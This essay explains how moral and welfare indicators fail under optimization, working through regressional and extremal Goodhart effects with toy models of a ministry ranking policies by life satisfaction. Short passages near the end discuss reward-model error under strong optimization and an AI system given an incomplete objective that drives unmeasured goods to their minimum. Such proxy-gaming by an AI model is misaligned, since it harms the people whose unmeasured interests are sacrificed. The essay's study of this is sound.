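# How Moral Indicators Fail When They Are Optimized: Regressional, Extremal, Causal and Adversarial Goodhart Effects

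## Moral indicators and Goodhart's law

A moral indicator is a measurable quantity that people take as a sign of how morally good a state of affairs is, or of whether a society is improving morally. Examples include average life satisfaction, the share of parliamentary seats that women hold, and the share of a population that condemns slavery. People rely on such numbers because nobody can observe moral improvement directly. But the numbers tend to become less trustworthy once people choose or act in order to raise them. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in monetary policy in 1975. The name covers several distinct mechanisms, and a precaution that works against one may do nothing about another.

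### A government that ranks policies by life satisfaction

Britain already has most of what it would need to govern by a moral indicator. Since April 2011 its Annual Population Survey has asked, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021). *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government guidance that departments must follow when they propose significant spending, defines the WELLBY, or wellbeing year, as a one-point change on this scale in one person's life satisfaction, lasting one year.

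A ministry could use WELLBYs to compare proposals. Suppose a mental-health service would raise the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.4 points for two years. That makes 8,000 WELLBYs, and if the service costs £16 million, each WELLBY costs £2,000. A road that costs the same and raises the life satisfaction of 100,000 people by 0.02 points for two years yields 4,000 WELLBYs at £4,000 each. A ministry that wanted the most reported satisfaction for its money would rank its proposals by cost per WELLBY and fund them, starting with the lowest, until the budget ran out.

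Researchers at the London School of Economics, led by the economist Richard Layard, have asked for something close to this. According to LSE's summary of their report, *Public spending must be justified by its wellbeing to cost ratio* (2024), the best policies produce the most wellbeing for each pound they cost the government. In *A waste of taxpayers’ money?*, Layard converts wellbeing gains into money and puts the ratio of benefit to cost for extra community policing as high as 12 to 1, while roads and bridges fall in the ranking. The UK government, by contrast, has officials rank options by summary measures of social value only as a first step, and only among options that serve the same objectives. Officials must then weigh risks, effects on different groups and benefits that nobody can price. The ministry in the example is therefore simplified, and closer to Layard's proposal than to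 current British practice.

The indicator here is reported life satisfaction, and the goal is whatever the ministry wanted it to track, presumably that people's lives go well. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write M for the indicator and G for the goal. The ministry uses M because it cannot observe G.

The ministry can use M for selection or intervention. In selection, it chooses among existing options by their scores, without changing whatever produces the scores. In intervention, it acts on the world to change the score or its causes. Both can put varying amounts of pressure on the indicator. For example, picking the best of three thousand proposals puts much more pressure on it than picking the best of three.

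Ranking policies involves both selection and intervention. The ministry selects a proposal on paper and then intervenes by carrying it out, but the scores it uses to choose come from statistical relationships between life satisfaction and other factors. For example, the UK government cites the finding that unemployed people are less happy than people in work, even after accounting for their lower income. A ranking based on such findings cannot show whether a particular job scheme would make its participants happier.

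### Three families of indicator

Welfare indicators, such as the life-satisfaction question, income and composite indices, measure how well lives go. Behind them is the view that a society improves morally as its members' welfare rises. The philosopher Peter Singer holds a strict form of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* presents him as a utilitarian for whom the objective moral truth consists in maximizing overall well-being while giving equal consideration to everyone's interests. The economist Friedrich Hayek held a looser version, in which progress is any refinement of social arrangements that better satisfies human desires. His main example was trade. The Encyclopedia's discussion includes the worry that trade makes people materially better off but is arguably morally harmful, because it widens inequalities of wealth and status.

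Inclusion indicators measure who counts morally or who takes part. One example is the share of seats in national parliaments held by women, which the United Nations tracks among the indicators for its Sustainable Development Goals. The underlying idea is a widening circle of moral concern, and Singer is again the best-known advocate. According to Albersmeier's summary in *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), Singer proposed in *The Expanding Circle* (first published in 1981) that moral progress consists foremost in recognizing more beings as worthy of moral consideration. This fits reasonably well with a focus on welfare, since a wider circle means more lives whose welfare counts. But the seat share covers only one group and one kind of participation, so it is a weak indicator of something as broad as Singer's circle.

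Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), also give inclusion a central place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider the extension of human rights to all human beings and of moral consideration to animals the best evidence that people can become more inclusive. They treat inclusion as only part of moral progress. Their list of nine kinds of progress, which they call incomplete, includes both a better understanding of who has moral standing and better moral motivation. Understanding can improve without motivation. People in Western societies grant animals more moral status than they did some decades ago, and many find factory farming hard to justify, yet most still buy its products. The gain would show up in a survey about the moral standing of animals but not in sales figures for meat.

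Consensus indicators measure how far people agree on a moral question. Gallup, the American polling company, asks adults in the United States each year whether each practice on a list is morally acceptable or morally wrong. The closer the answers on a practice are to unanimous, the greater the agreement. Such indicators draw on the view that moral opinion converges as people come to see what is right. The American philosopher Michael Huemer uses this idea to argue that liberal values are true. He points to a sharp decline over recent centuries in torture, war, slavery, capital punishment and colonialism, among other things, and reads it as a coherent shift towards liberal morality, which he thinks the truth of liberal values would best explain.

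Huemer therefore treats convergence as evidence of moral truth rather than claiming that progress consists in agreement. He also relies on the direction of the trend, which a measure of agreement alone doesn't capture. If the share of people who condemn a practice rises from 10 to 50 percent, agreement falls, even though opinion may have moved in the right direction. The pragmatist philosopher Philip Kitcher comes closer to making agreement part of the standard itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a solution to a moral problem justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation. The participants would have full information and mutual sympathy, conditions that opinion polls don't meet.

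Philosophers dispute whether any of these trends constitutes moral progress or is only a sign of it. Some avoid the question. Dale Jamieson starts from cases he thinks any plausible index must recognize as progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the reduction of poverty, and concedes that his list may reflect the bias of a liberal culture. Albersmeier notes that Evans uses a "proxy property" as the criterion of progress instead of defining it explicitly. Albersmeier's own account is more demanding, because she separates moral progress from improvements in states of affairs that have nothing to do with moral agents. If a disease died out by itself and life satisfaction rose as a result, the world would improve without anyone becoming morally better.

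This dispute bears on Goodhart's law because the law needs a gap between M and G. Someone who holds that moral progress simply is rising welfare has not closed that gap: welfare is then the goal, but the indicator is still an answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who regards rising welfare as a mere sign of progress has two gaps to watch, one between the survey answer and welfare and another between welfare and progress. (That people also disagree about what "welfare" and "inclusion" mean is a separate difficulty.)

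### Goodhart, Campbell and the slogan

Goodhart was writing about the money supply. In 1970 he and Andrew Crockett had investigated whether the quantity of money was a leading indicator of output and prices, and according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) their first results suggested quite a stable relationship. The relationship did not last, and in his 1975 paper on British monetary management Goodhart drew the general lesson that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* quotes a different wording, which it cites to 1984. That version specifies that a government is relying on the regularity, and it omits "tend to", so the collapse is stated as certain.

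At about the same time, the American social scientist Donald Campbell formulated his own law, thinking of education and other social fields. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he argued, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number becomes, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant, who quote both laws, say Campbell's arguably came first.

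The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, from Unintended Consequences, credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with this summary of Goodhart. Strathern was writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and she observed that the auditors examined the institution's provision for education more than the education of the students. The slogan itself has since become known as Goodhart's law. The neuroscientist Oliver Braganza, for example, calls it "Goodhart's Law" in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023).

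The three sentences make different claims. Goodhart's is about a correlation, and it can be true even when no one is dishonest. Campbell's is about people who have a reason to corrupt the number. It treats the damage as a matter of degree, and it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the number. When a school drills its pupils for a test, for example, the scores become less meaningful, and the pupils may also learn less. The slogan leaves out both the correlation and the corruption, and it treats the damage as all or nothing.

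The slogan is too strong if taken literally. Braganza and three colleagues compared such failures across economics, education, biology and AI. Braganza told the University of Bonn that relying on a proxy creates pressure that pushes the measure away from its goal, but the measure need not become useless. Other forces can limit this pressure. For example, a firm whose internal performance targets led it to make unusable products would not survive in a competitive market, so its managers have a strong reason to watch for the problem. It is much less clear what would limit the pressure in a ministry maximizing life satisfaction.

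A ministry that knew only Goodhart's law would expect the link between employment and life satisfaction to weaken once it based a policy on that link. If it also knew Campbell's law, it would monitor the agencies that report the figures too. The slogan would give it reason to be suspicious without identifying what to suspect.

### Four kinds of failure

As David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant point out, nobody had formally defined these terms, and people had come to use each of them more and more broadly. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, responded in 2017 by sorting the failures by mechanism, and found at least four. His 2018 paper with Manheim kept the four categories and subdivided some of them. It defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper covers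 public policy, economic regulation and AI, and Manheim and Garrabrant think AI makes the problem especially pressing because it increases the power available to optimize a proxy. None of their examples concerns moral progress, but the four types apply to it fairly easily.

Regressional failure occurs because selecting high scores also selects favourable errors. If the ministry surveys participants in forty pilot schemes and keeps the one with the largest reported gain in life satisfaction, that scheme is probably good, but chance probably also raised its result. Its real benefit is therefore likely to be smaller than the reported gain.

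In an extremal failure, the usual relation between an indicator and its goal breaks down at extreme scores. Among countries with free debate, for example, greater agreement on a moral question may well go with better-justified opinions. But selecting the country with the greatest agreement could pick out one where people are afraid to dissent.

Causal failure occurs when an intervention raises the indicator in a way that does not advance the goal. The share of assembly seats held by women may ordinarily reflect how much say women have in public life, but a ruler who strips the assembly of its powers and then fills half of it with women raises the share without giving women more say.

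Adversarial failure requires other agents with their own aims, who influence the indicator because someone uses it to make decisions. If grants to charities depend on their clients' life satisfaction, a charity that needs the money may survey only its satisfied clients.

Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone. A historian who searches the records for the century with the highest welfare doesn't change the past, but can still pick a century whose records overstate its welfare by chance, or one so unlike the others that the same score means something different. Causal failure requires an intervention, and one can often recognize it by asking what the same score would have meant if nobody had engineered it. For example, if women had won half the seats in an assembly through ordinary elections, that would have been decent evidence of women's influence. Manheim and Garrabrant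 stress that even a regulator who understands the system perfectly can change the relationship between the indicator and the goal by acting on it.

The adversarial kind is distinct because other agents cause the failure. They may select, as the charity does when it picks its respondents, or they may intervene, and either way they can produce any of the other three failures. This is one reason the four often occur together and the borders between them are not always sharp.

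Suppose a thousand charities apply for the ministry's grants and some of them survey only satisfied clients. The ministry funds the ten with the highest scores, which favors charities that manipulated their samples and charities that were lucky. Those ten scores may also be higher than any that researchers have checked against how clients' lives were actually going. The ministry then tells all the other charities to copy the winners' methods. If the winners scored highest because of how they chose respondents, reported satisfaction will rise across the sector while no client is better off. The ministry could not tell from the scores alone how much each mechanism had contributed.

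## Regressional failure: selecting on a noisy indicator

The best of the ministry's forty pilot schemes will fall short of its reported gain by an amount that depends on the errors in the surveys. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the goal, a short formula gives the shortfall. The shortfall can equal the entire reported gain when a few errors are enormous, or when errors are largest where people are worst off.

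### The reliability formula

We can write the indicator as M = G + error, measuring M and G from their averages so that zero represents an average policy. We assume that the goal and the error follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent, so a policy's true quality doesn't help predict the error in its score. The variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, is then the sum of the variances of the goal and the error: Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(error).

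The ministry sees a score m and wants the best guess of G. Suppose it guesses some fixed multiple of the score, b × M. The guess misses by G − bM. If the miss tended to rise or fall with the score, the ministry could improve its guess by changing b, so the right b makes the miss uncorrelated with M. The covariance between the miss and the score is Var(G) − b × Var(M), which is zero when b = Var(G)/Var(M). Under normal distributions, a miss that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, and so averages zero at every score. Therefore:

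expected G at score m = m × Var(G)/Var(M)

The ratio is the indicator's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. It runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Manheim and Garrabrant use the same model but let the error have a constant bias, which raises every score equally and so doesn't change the ranking. They call the regressional effect the simplest Goodhart effect and the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure.

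In this illustration, the ministry uses a welfare indicator with a reliability of 0.6 to pick the top-scoring policy from a pool. All figures are in standard deviations of the score (the square root of its variance) and are averages over many such choices.

| Policies in the pool | Top score | What it delivers | Shortfall | Best policy in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
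| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 1.54 | 2.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 3.77 |

As the pool grows, the shortfall grows, but the chosen policy also gets better. Searching 10,000 policies instead of 100 raises the chosen policy's G by about 0.8, while its score rises by 1.3. The ministry should therefore still choose the highest scorer, but it shouldn't take the score at face value. The last column gives the best policy the ministry could have picked if it had been able to see G, and it misses that policy fairly often. A policy that scores one standard deviation above another is truly better about four times in five.

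### How noisy are the indicators?

Researchers can estimate reliability by asking people the same question twice. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the two answers share only the true value, and the correlation between them equals the reliability. In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2007) asked 229 employed women in Texas a standard life-satisfaction question on two Thursdays two weeks apart. The answers correlated at 0.59. Net affect, the balance of good over bad feelings across a day that the women reconstructed in a diary, correlated at 0.64. Their reports of household income correlated at 0.96. An older study they cite found correlations between 0.40 and 0.66 when people answered a life-satisfaction question twice within an hour.

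Mood accounts for part of this. Krueger and Schkade mention evidence that finding a dime just before filling in a questionnaire can change how satisfied people say they are with their lives. A good mood is real while it lasts, so it counts as error only if the ministry cares about the year rather than today. Lucas and Donnellan, in *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (2012), used long-running panel surveys from four countries to separate such passing but real changes from random error. Their reliability estimates were higher, between 0.68 and 0.74. Retest figures can also overstate reliability, because a person who always answers generously makes the same error both times.

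A toy reliability of 0.6 is thus realistic for one person's answer. The ministry, however, compares averages over many people, which cancels much of the noise, and Krueger and Schkade consider the measures most useful for comparing group means. But real differences between policies are also much smaller than differences between people. Suppose that answers vary between people with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the true effects of policies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A trial that compares 200 participants with 200 non-participants estimates an effect with a standard error of 0.2 points, so the reliability of the policy ranking is only 0.5. With 800 people in each group, it rises to 0.8. The question's reliability of 0.6 would therefore overstate the reliability of the ranking in the smaller trial and understate it in the larger one.

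Surveys of attitudes, which can serve as inclusion indicators, have the same problem, and its severity depends on sample size. Suppose fifty countries each poll 1,000 people on whether a certain minority should have equal rights. Around 70 percent say yes, and true support varies between countries with a standard deviation of 10 points. Sampling error is then about 1.4 points and reliability is about 0.98, so the ranking is sound as far as sampling goes, though the question may not mean quite the same thing in different languages. If the countries are instead ranked by the views of a subgroup with only 50 respondents per country, the sampling error rises to about 6.5 points and the reliability falls to 0.7.

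Sampling error is a bigger problem when measuring moral progress, because the change between two polls contains the sampling error of both. If true support in a typical country moves by about 2 points between polls, the reliability of a ranking by change is just under 0.5, even with the full thousand respondents each time. So a survey that is excellent for finding the most inclusive country can be poor for finding the one improving fastest.

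The highest scores on a consensus indicator can be entirely due to noise. Suppose that 1,000 statements each have a true approval of exactly 60 percent, and that 30 people vote on each. The average statement gets 18 votes in favor, but the top one will typically get about 26, or 87 percent. Because the statements don't differ in true approval, the indicator's reliability is zero, and 30 new voters would be expected to give the top statement only 18 votes. With 300 votes per statement, the top one would show about 69 percent. Uneven turnout distorts the ranking further. If another 1,000 such statements had only 10 votes each, about six would be approved unanimously, and a platform that sorts by percentage approval would put those six first.

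### Why the top scorers differ

Two indicators can correlate strongly across a whole population and still rank different members first. If two welfare indicators correlate at 0.7 across 150 countries, the country that ranks first on one would be expected to rank about sixth on the other, and a rank near twentieth would not be surprising. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "tails come apart". It happens for the same reason that underlies the reliability formula. To rank first out of 150, a country normally needs a high value both on whatever the two indicators share and on something that only the first indicator measures, which does not raise its score on the second.

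Life evaluation and daily emotion are a pair of this kind. Krueger and Schkade found that life satisfaction correlates much more strongly with income than net affect does. Random noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two measures are about equally reliable. If the same pattern holds between countries, a ranking by life evaluation will favor rich countries more than a ranking by how people felt yesterday. A larger sample would not reconcile the two rankings, because part of the gap comes from different conceptions of welfare.

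### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is the average of the highest estimate, which is 0.85. With thirty options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

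Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their paper put it at 0.22 when the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation. The analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time in that case, so an analyst can easily choose correctly and still overestimate the option's value.

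Unbiased estimates disappoint on average when the ministry uses them to select policies. "Unbiased" means that, for a given true value, the errors average out to zero. But the ministry has only the estimates when it decides, and among policies with very high estimates the errors are positive on average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst states how much true values probably vary, and then pulls each estimate towards the average according to how noisy it is. If true values and errors are normally distributed, this means multiplying each estimate by its reliability. The adjustment changes the forecasts, but it can change the ranking only if some estimates are more reliable than others. In the earlier toy example, a trial with 3,600 people has a reliability of 0.9 and a trial with 100 people has a reliability of 0.2. A reported gain of 0.3 points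 from the large trial shrinks to 0.27, while a reported gain of 0.5 from the small one shrinks to 0.10, so the ministry should choose the policy from the large trial even though its reported gain is lower.

One way to get the starting assumption is to estimate the spread of true values from the whole set of options, using what statisticians call a hierarchical model. Smith and Winkler do this, and so does an overlapping paper from the following year, according to a co-author's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* objects that such corrections are often unrealistic when donors choose between causes under poorly understood uncertainty, and that not all uncertainty can be expressed as precise probabilities. The objection seems right for a ranking of untried social reforms, since there may be no comparable past reforms from which to estimate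 the spread, but it has much less force against a ranking of forty similar pilot schemes.

### When a few errors are enormous

So far, more selection has always helped, at least a little. That result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Personal wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, unlike adult height.

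The shape of the distributions matters because it determines the most likely explanation for a very high score. Under normal distributions, large deviations are so rare that a very high score is more likely to come from a good policy with a lucky error than from an ordinary policy with a gigantic error. The goal therefore accounts for a fixed share of the score, equal to the reliability. Under heavy-tailed errors, a single gigantic error becomes the more likely explanation, and the policy itself may be ordinary.

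Searching more policies can wipe out the gain from selection. In a toy case, reliability stays at 0.6, but one policy in a thousand has a processing mistake that adds between 10 and 1,000 standard deviations to its score. A ministry that searches 100 policies has a 90 percent chance of encountering no such mistake, and its average gain is about 1.4, nearly as much as before. If it searches 10,000 policies, about ten will have mistakes, and one of those will almost certainly score highest. The size of the mistake determines which one, so the ministry can expect only an average policy.

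*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for selecting options that score above a threshold when the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal value of the selected options approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit.

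El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, plotted how the expected goal changes as selection gets stricter, for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. The expected goal first rises, then drops sharply and ends where it began. From cases like this they draw a rough rule that if indicator and goal correlate at 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

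That rule is too pessimistic as general advice. In one of their examples, the goal has a power-law tail as well, and selection becomes harmful only around the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1, and extreme selection works very well. This might be true for a ministry if a few policies really are hundreds of times better than the rest.

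### When the error depends on the goal

The other assumption, independence, can fail even when every error is normal and unbiased. Suppose that life goes well in half of all regions (G = 1) and badly in the other half (G = −1). Errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the good regions, which have competent statistical offices, and 2 in the bad regions, which have hardly any working offices. Good regions then make up about three quarters of those that score above 1, a quarter of those above 2, and one in 700 of those above 3. A ministry looking for the best place to imitate from this last group would almost certainly choose one of the worst.

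El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that this can go on without limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is lower. As selection becomes more extreme, the expected goal falls towards minus infinity. Kwa and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which measurement errors affect only policies of ordinary quality, not very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary policies whose errors raised their scores, so the expected goal stays in the ordinary range.

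Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the 2024 work to dependent errors. They write M = G + error, as here, although one line of their model section prints it the other way round. When goal and error are jointly normal, they find that the expected goal keeps growing with the score at the rate

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c)

where c is the covariance between goal and error. With c = 0 this is the reliability again. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, and the assumption is doing real work. Say that the error has four times the variance of the goal and that c is −1.5 when Var(G) is 1. The rate is then −0.25, and higher scores go with worse outcomes. Something like this could happen if people with hard lives came to expect little and overstated how well their lives were going.

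Their example with a heavy tail gives a worse result. The goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error tends to be largest when the goal is close to 0. For one choice of parameters, options that score above 20 have an average goal of about 1/400. A lighter error tail makes the goal approach its minimum faster in this example, so a lighter tail doesn't prevent the failure when the large errors occur on the worst options.

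The two papers define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart effects differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify mainly by the correlation between indicator and goal among top scorers, calling the effect weak when the correlation is near zero and strong when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify by what happens to the goal. In their benign case, the correlation among top scorers fades to zero while the goal still goes to its maximum. In the weak case, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

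| Case | Expected goal under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal error | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Evenly spread goal, independent power-law error | Returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed error, worst where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum, or without limit | Infinite | Strong |

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the average "catastrophic", while Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "weak". The table of policies at the start is an example of the benign case. The top two of 10,000 policies typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation in score, and the higher scorer is truly better a little under 60 percent of the time. The score is therefore nearly useless for choosing among the top policies, though all of them are good.

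### Could moral indicators have heavy-tailed errors?

There is little direct evidence, because measuring the error requires knowing the goal. Kwa and colleagues tested this indirectly in 2024 on reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgment. The scores that two small or medium-sized reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts were mostly close to normally distributed and consistent with light tails. However, they observed the scores rather than the errors, and only for models of that time. They also noted that real quality had still fallen under strong optimization in earlier experiments, and suggested that this may be because the errors depend on the goal.

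An average of answers between 0 and 10 cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, since no error can exceed 10 points. But true differences between policies may be a few tenths of a point, so an error of 3 points would be far larger than the differences being measured. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well.

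The danger is greater for numbers that officials calculate from the survey answers. Cost per WELLBY is a ratio. If the errors in cost estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percent, roughly one estimate in a thousand will fall between zero and a tenth of the true cost, making the policy look at least ten times as cost-effective as it is. Multiplication has a similar effect. If an official estimates the total gain by multiplying the number of people reached, the effect on each and how long it lasts, the errors multiply too. The product of many such factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the lognormal case mathematically. Their numerical results suggest that the goal rises, falls and then rises again, but they warn that the computations may be unreliable.

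Feedback is another possible source of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user, and selected the version with the highest estimated user satisfaction from 100,000 candidates. The estimate's only error was to understate how much past content would shape what the user wanted next, and estimated and true satisfaction still correlated at 0.8. The selected version had an estimated value of about 61,000 but a true value of 986. The best version had a true value of about 56,500. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the result as suggestive, not as evidence about real systems. A policy that changes what people expect from life could produce the same kind of error in a satisfaction survey.

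Capping extreme scores limits the damage, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. But a cap also hides policies that really are exceptional. The ministry can instead survey the winner again. With normal errors and a reliability of 0.6, a policy that scored 3.85 should come back at about 2.3, and a second score near zero would suggest that the first was a fluke. The second survey has to be independent of the first, because if the same office divides by the same mistaken cost estimate, the policy will come first again.

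## Extremal failure: scores beyond the range where the indicator was checked

Repeating a survey can show whether a high score was luck, but not whether it still means what lower scores meant. Suppose a region reports an average life satisfaction of 9.6, and reports 9.6 again when the ministry repeats the survey. Luck is then an unlikely explanation. But if every study linking life satisfaction to health, friendship and other signs of a good life covered regions that scored between 5 and 8, nobody has checked whether the link holds at 9.6, and the ministry is only hoping that it does.

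### Two ways for a relation to break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal failure. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the same relation between indicator and goal holds at every score, but the ministry uses a simplified version of it. The ministry may have had too few observations to find the true relation, or preferred a simpler measure. The simplification does little harm until selection pushes the score into a range where the missing terms are large.

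As a toy example, suppose the goal value G and the score M, both measured from their averages, are related by G = M − M³/100. A score of 1 goes with a goal value of 0.99, and a score of 2 with 1.92. A ministry whose data stop at 2 would reasonably conclude that G equals M. But G peaks at about 3.85, when the score is 5.8, and falls back to zero at a score of 10. Scores above 10 go with outcomes worse than average.

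In the second form, a change in regime, the relation itself differs beyond some boundary, so even a perfect account of the ordinary range is wrong outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples from wind. The measurement changes when the wind exceeds an instrument's design limits, because the instrument may then read too low. The process that produces the wind changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where wind speed has a different relation to height. Life-satisfaction surveys have a similar measurement problem, because someone who already answers 10 cannot report a further improvement. The underlying process can also change, as in the country where people agree because they are afraid to dissent.

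Detecting the two forms requires different evidence. Better data from the ordinary range can in principle reveal a missing term, although in the toy formula the ministry would have to detect a discrepancy of 0.08 at a score of 2, which survey noise could easily hide. To detect a change in regime, the ministry needs observations from beyond the boundary or a good theory of what produces the scores, because no amount of data from the ordinary range can reveal it.

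### A cloud of points with an edge

Garrabrant gives an example in which a limit on the possible policies stops the correlation between score and goal from holding at the highest scores. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its score M on the horizontal axis and its goal value G on the vertical axis. The points form a bell-shaped cloud that slopes upward, since better policies usually score higher. Only the policies inside a circle around the centre of the cloud are possible. The point furthest to the right in the circle has the highest possible score, but its goal value is only average because it is level with the centre.

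To see when the boundary starts to matter, suppose M and G each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 4.

| Score | Policies searched to find one this high, roughly | Average G at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 45 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 200,000 | 1.7 |
| 3.9 | 2 billion | 0.7 |

Searching more policies finds better ones, up to about a thousand. Beyond that, the circle excludes most of the points that would have combined a very high score with a very high goal value, so the average G of the policies found falls, whereas with two uncut bell curves it would have kept rising. The correlation across the whole cloud remains close to 0.8 because the misleading points are rare, and a statistician who drew a thousand policies at random would see nothing wrong.

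A ministry that steered towards higher scores could reach the last row much sooner than one that searched at random, which would almost never get there. A budget would limit how high the ministry could push the score.

### Happiness measured, beauty unmeasured

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a case with two valuable things, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The true value of a situation is x + y. Resources are limited, so that

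2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x and y both at least 0.

Because of the powers of two, each extra unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before, and the same is true of beauty. The best situation therefore splits the resources equally, with x and y both about 3.32 and their sum about 6.64.

Suppose that nobody can measure beauty, and a ministry maximizes happiness alone. The country ends with no beauty, and 2^x can then be at most 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25. This is considerably worse than the total of 6 if the country started at (3, 3), but slightly better than the total of 4 if it started at (2, 2).

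Neth makes no assumption about the route. One natural route from (3, 3) leaves beauty alone until the spare resources run out:

| Happiness | Beauty | Total | Beauty lost per further unit of happiness, at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | none |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | no more beauty to lose |

Happiness and total value rise together at first, so the ministry would have good reason to think its indicator was working. But gaining the last quarter unit of happiness means giving up two units of beauty. A ministry that starts at (2, 2) can move to (4, 2) without losing any beauty, for a total of 6, but it loses most of that gain if it continues to maximum happiness. Comparing only the start and the end would miss the rise and fall in total value between them.

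### What optimization does to unmeasured goods

Neth's example uses a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper considers a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete objective, but the mathematics is the same whatever does the optimizing. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, each of which has a lowest possible value. The indicator covers only some of these attributes and increases with each one it covers. Every attribute uses up resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.

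Their first theorem states that if optimization settles at a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose the final state had more beauty than the minimum. The optimizer could cut beauty slightly and use the freed resources to increase happiness, which would raise the score, so the state could not have been the maximum.

The proof assumes that cutting one good frees resources that can be used to increase another. If people could be happy only in beautiful surroundings, cutting beauty would not allow more happiness, and the argument would fail. The theorem therefore applies better to goods that compete for money or time, such as a school's exam results and its music lessons, than to goods that support each other, as health and friendship often do.

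Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. As the system optimizes this objective, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. If none of the four can go below zero, the system ends with a total of about 14, whereas an even split would have given 20. Total value eventually falls below where it began no matter which two attributes the objective contains.

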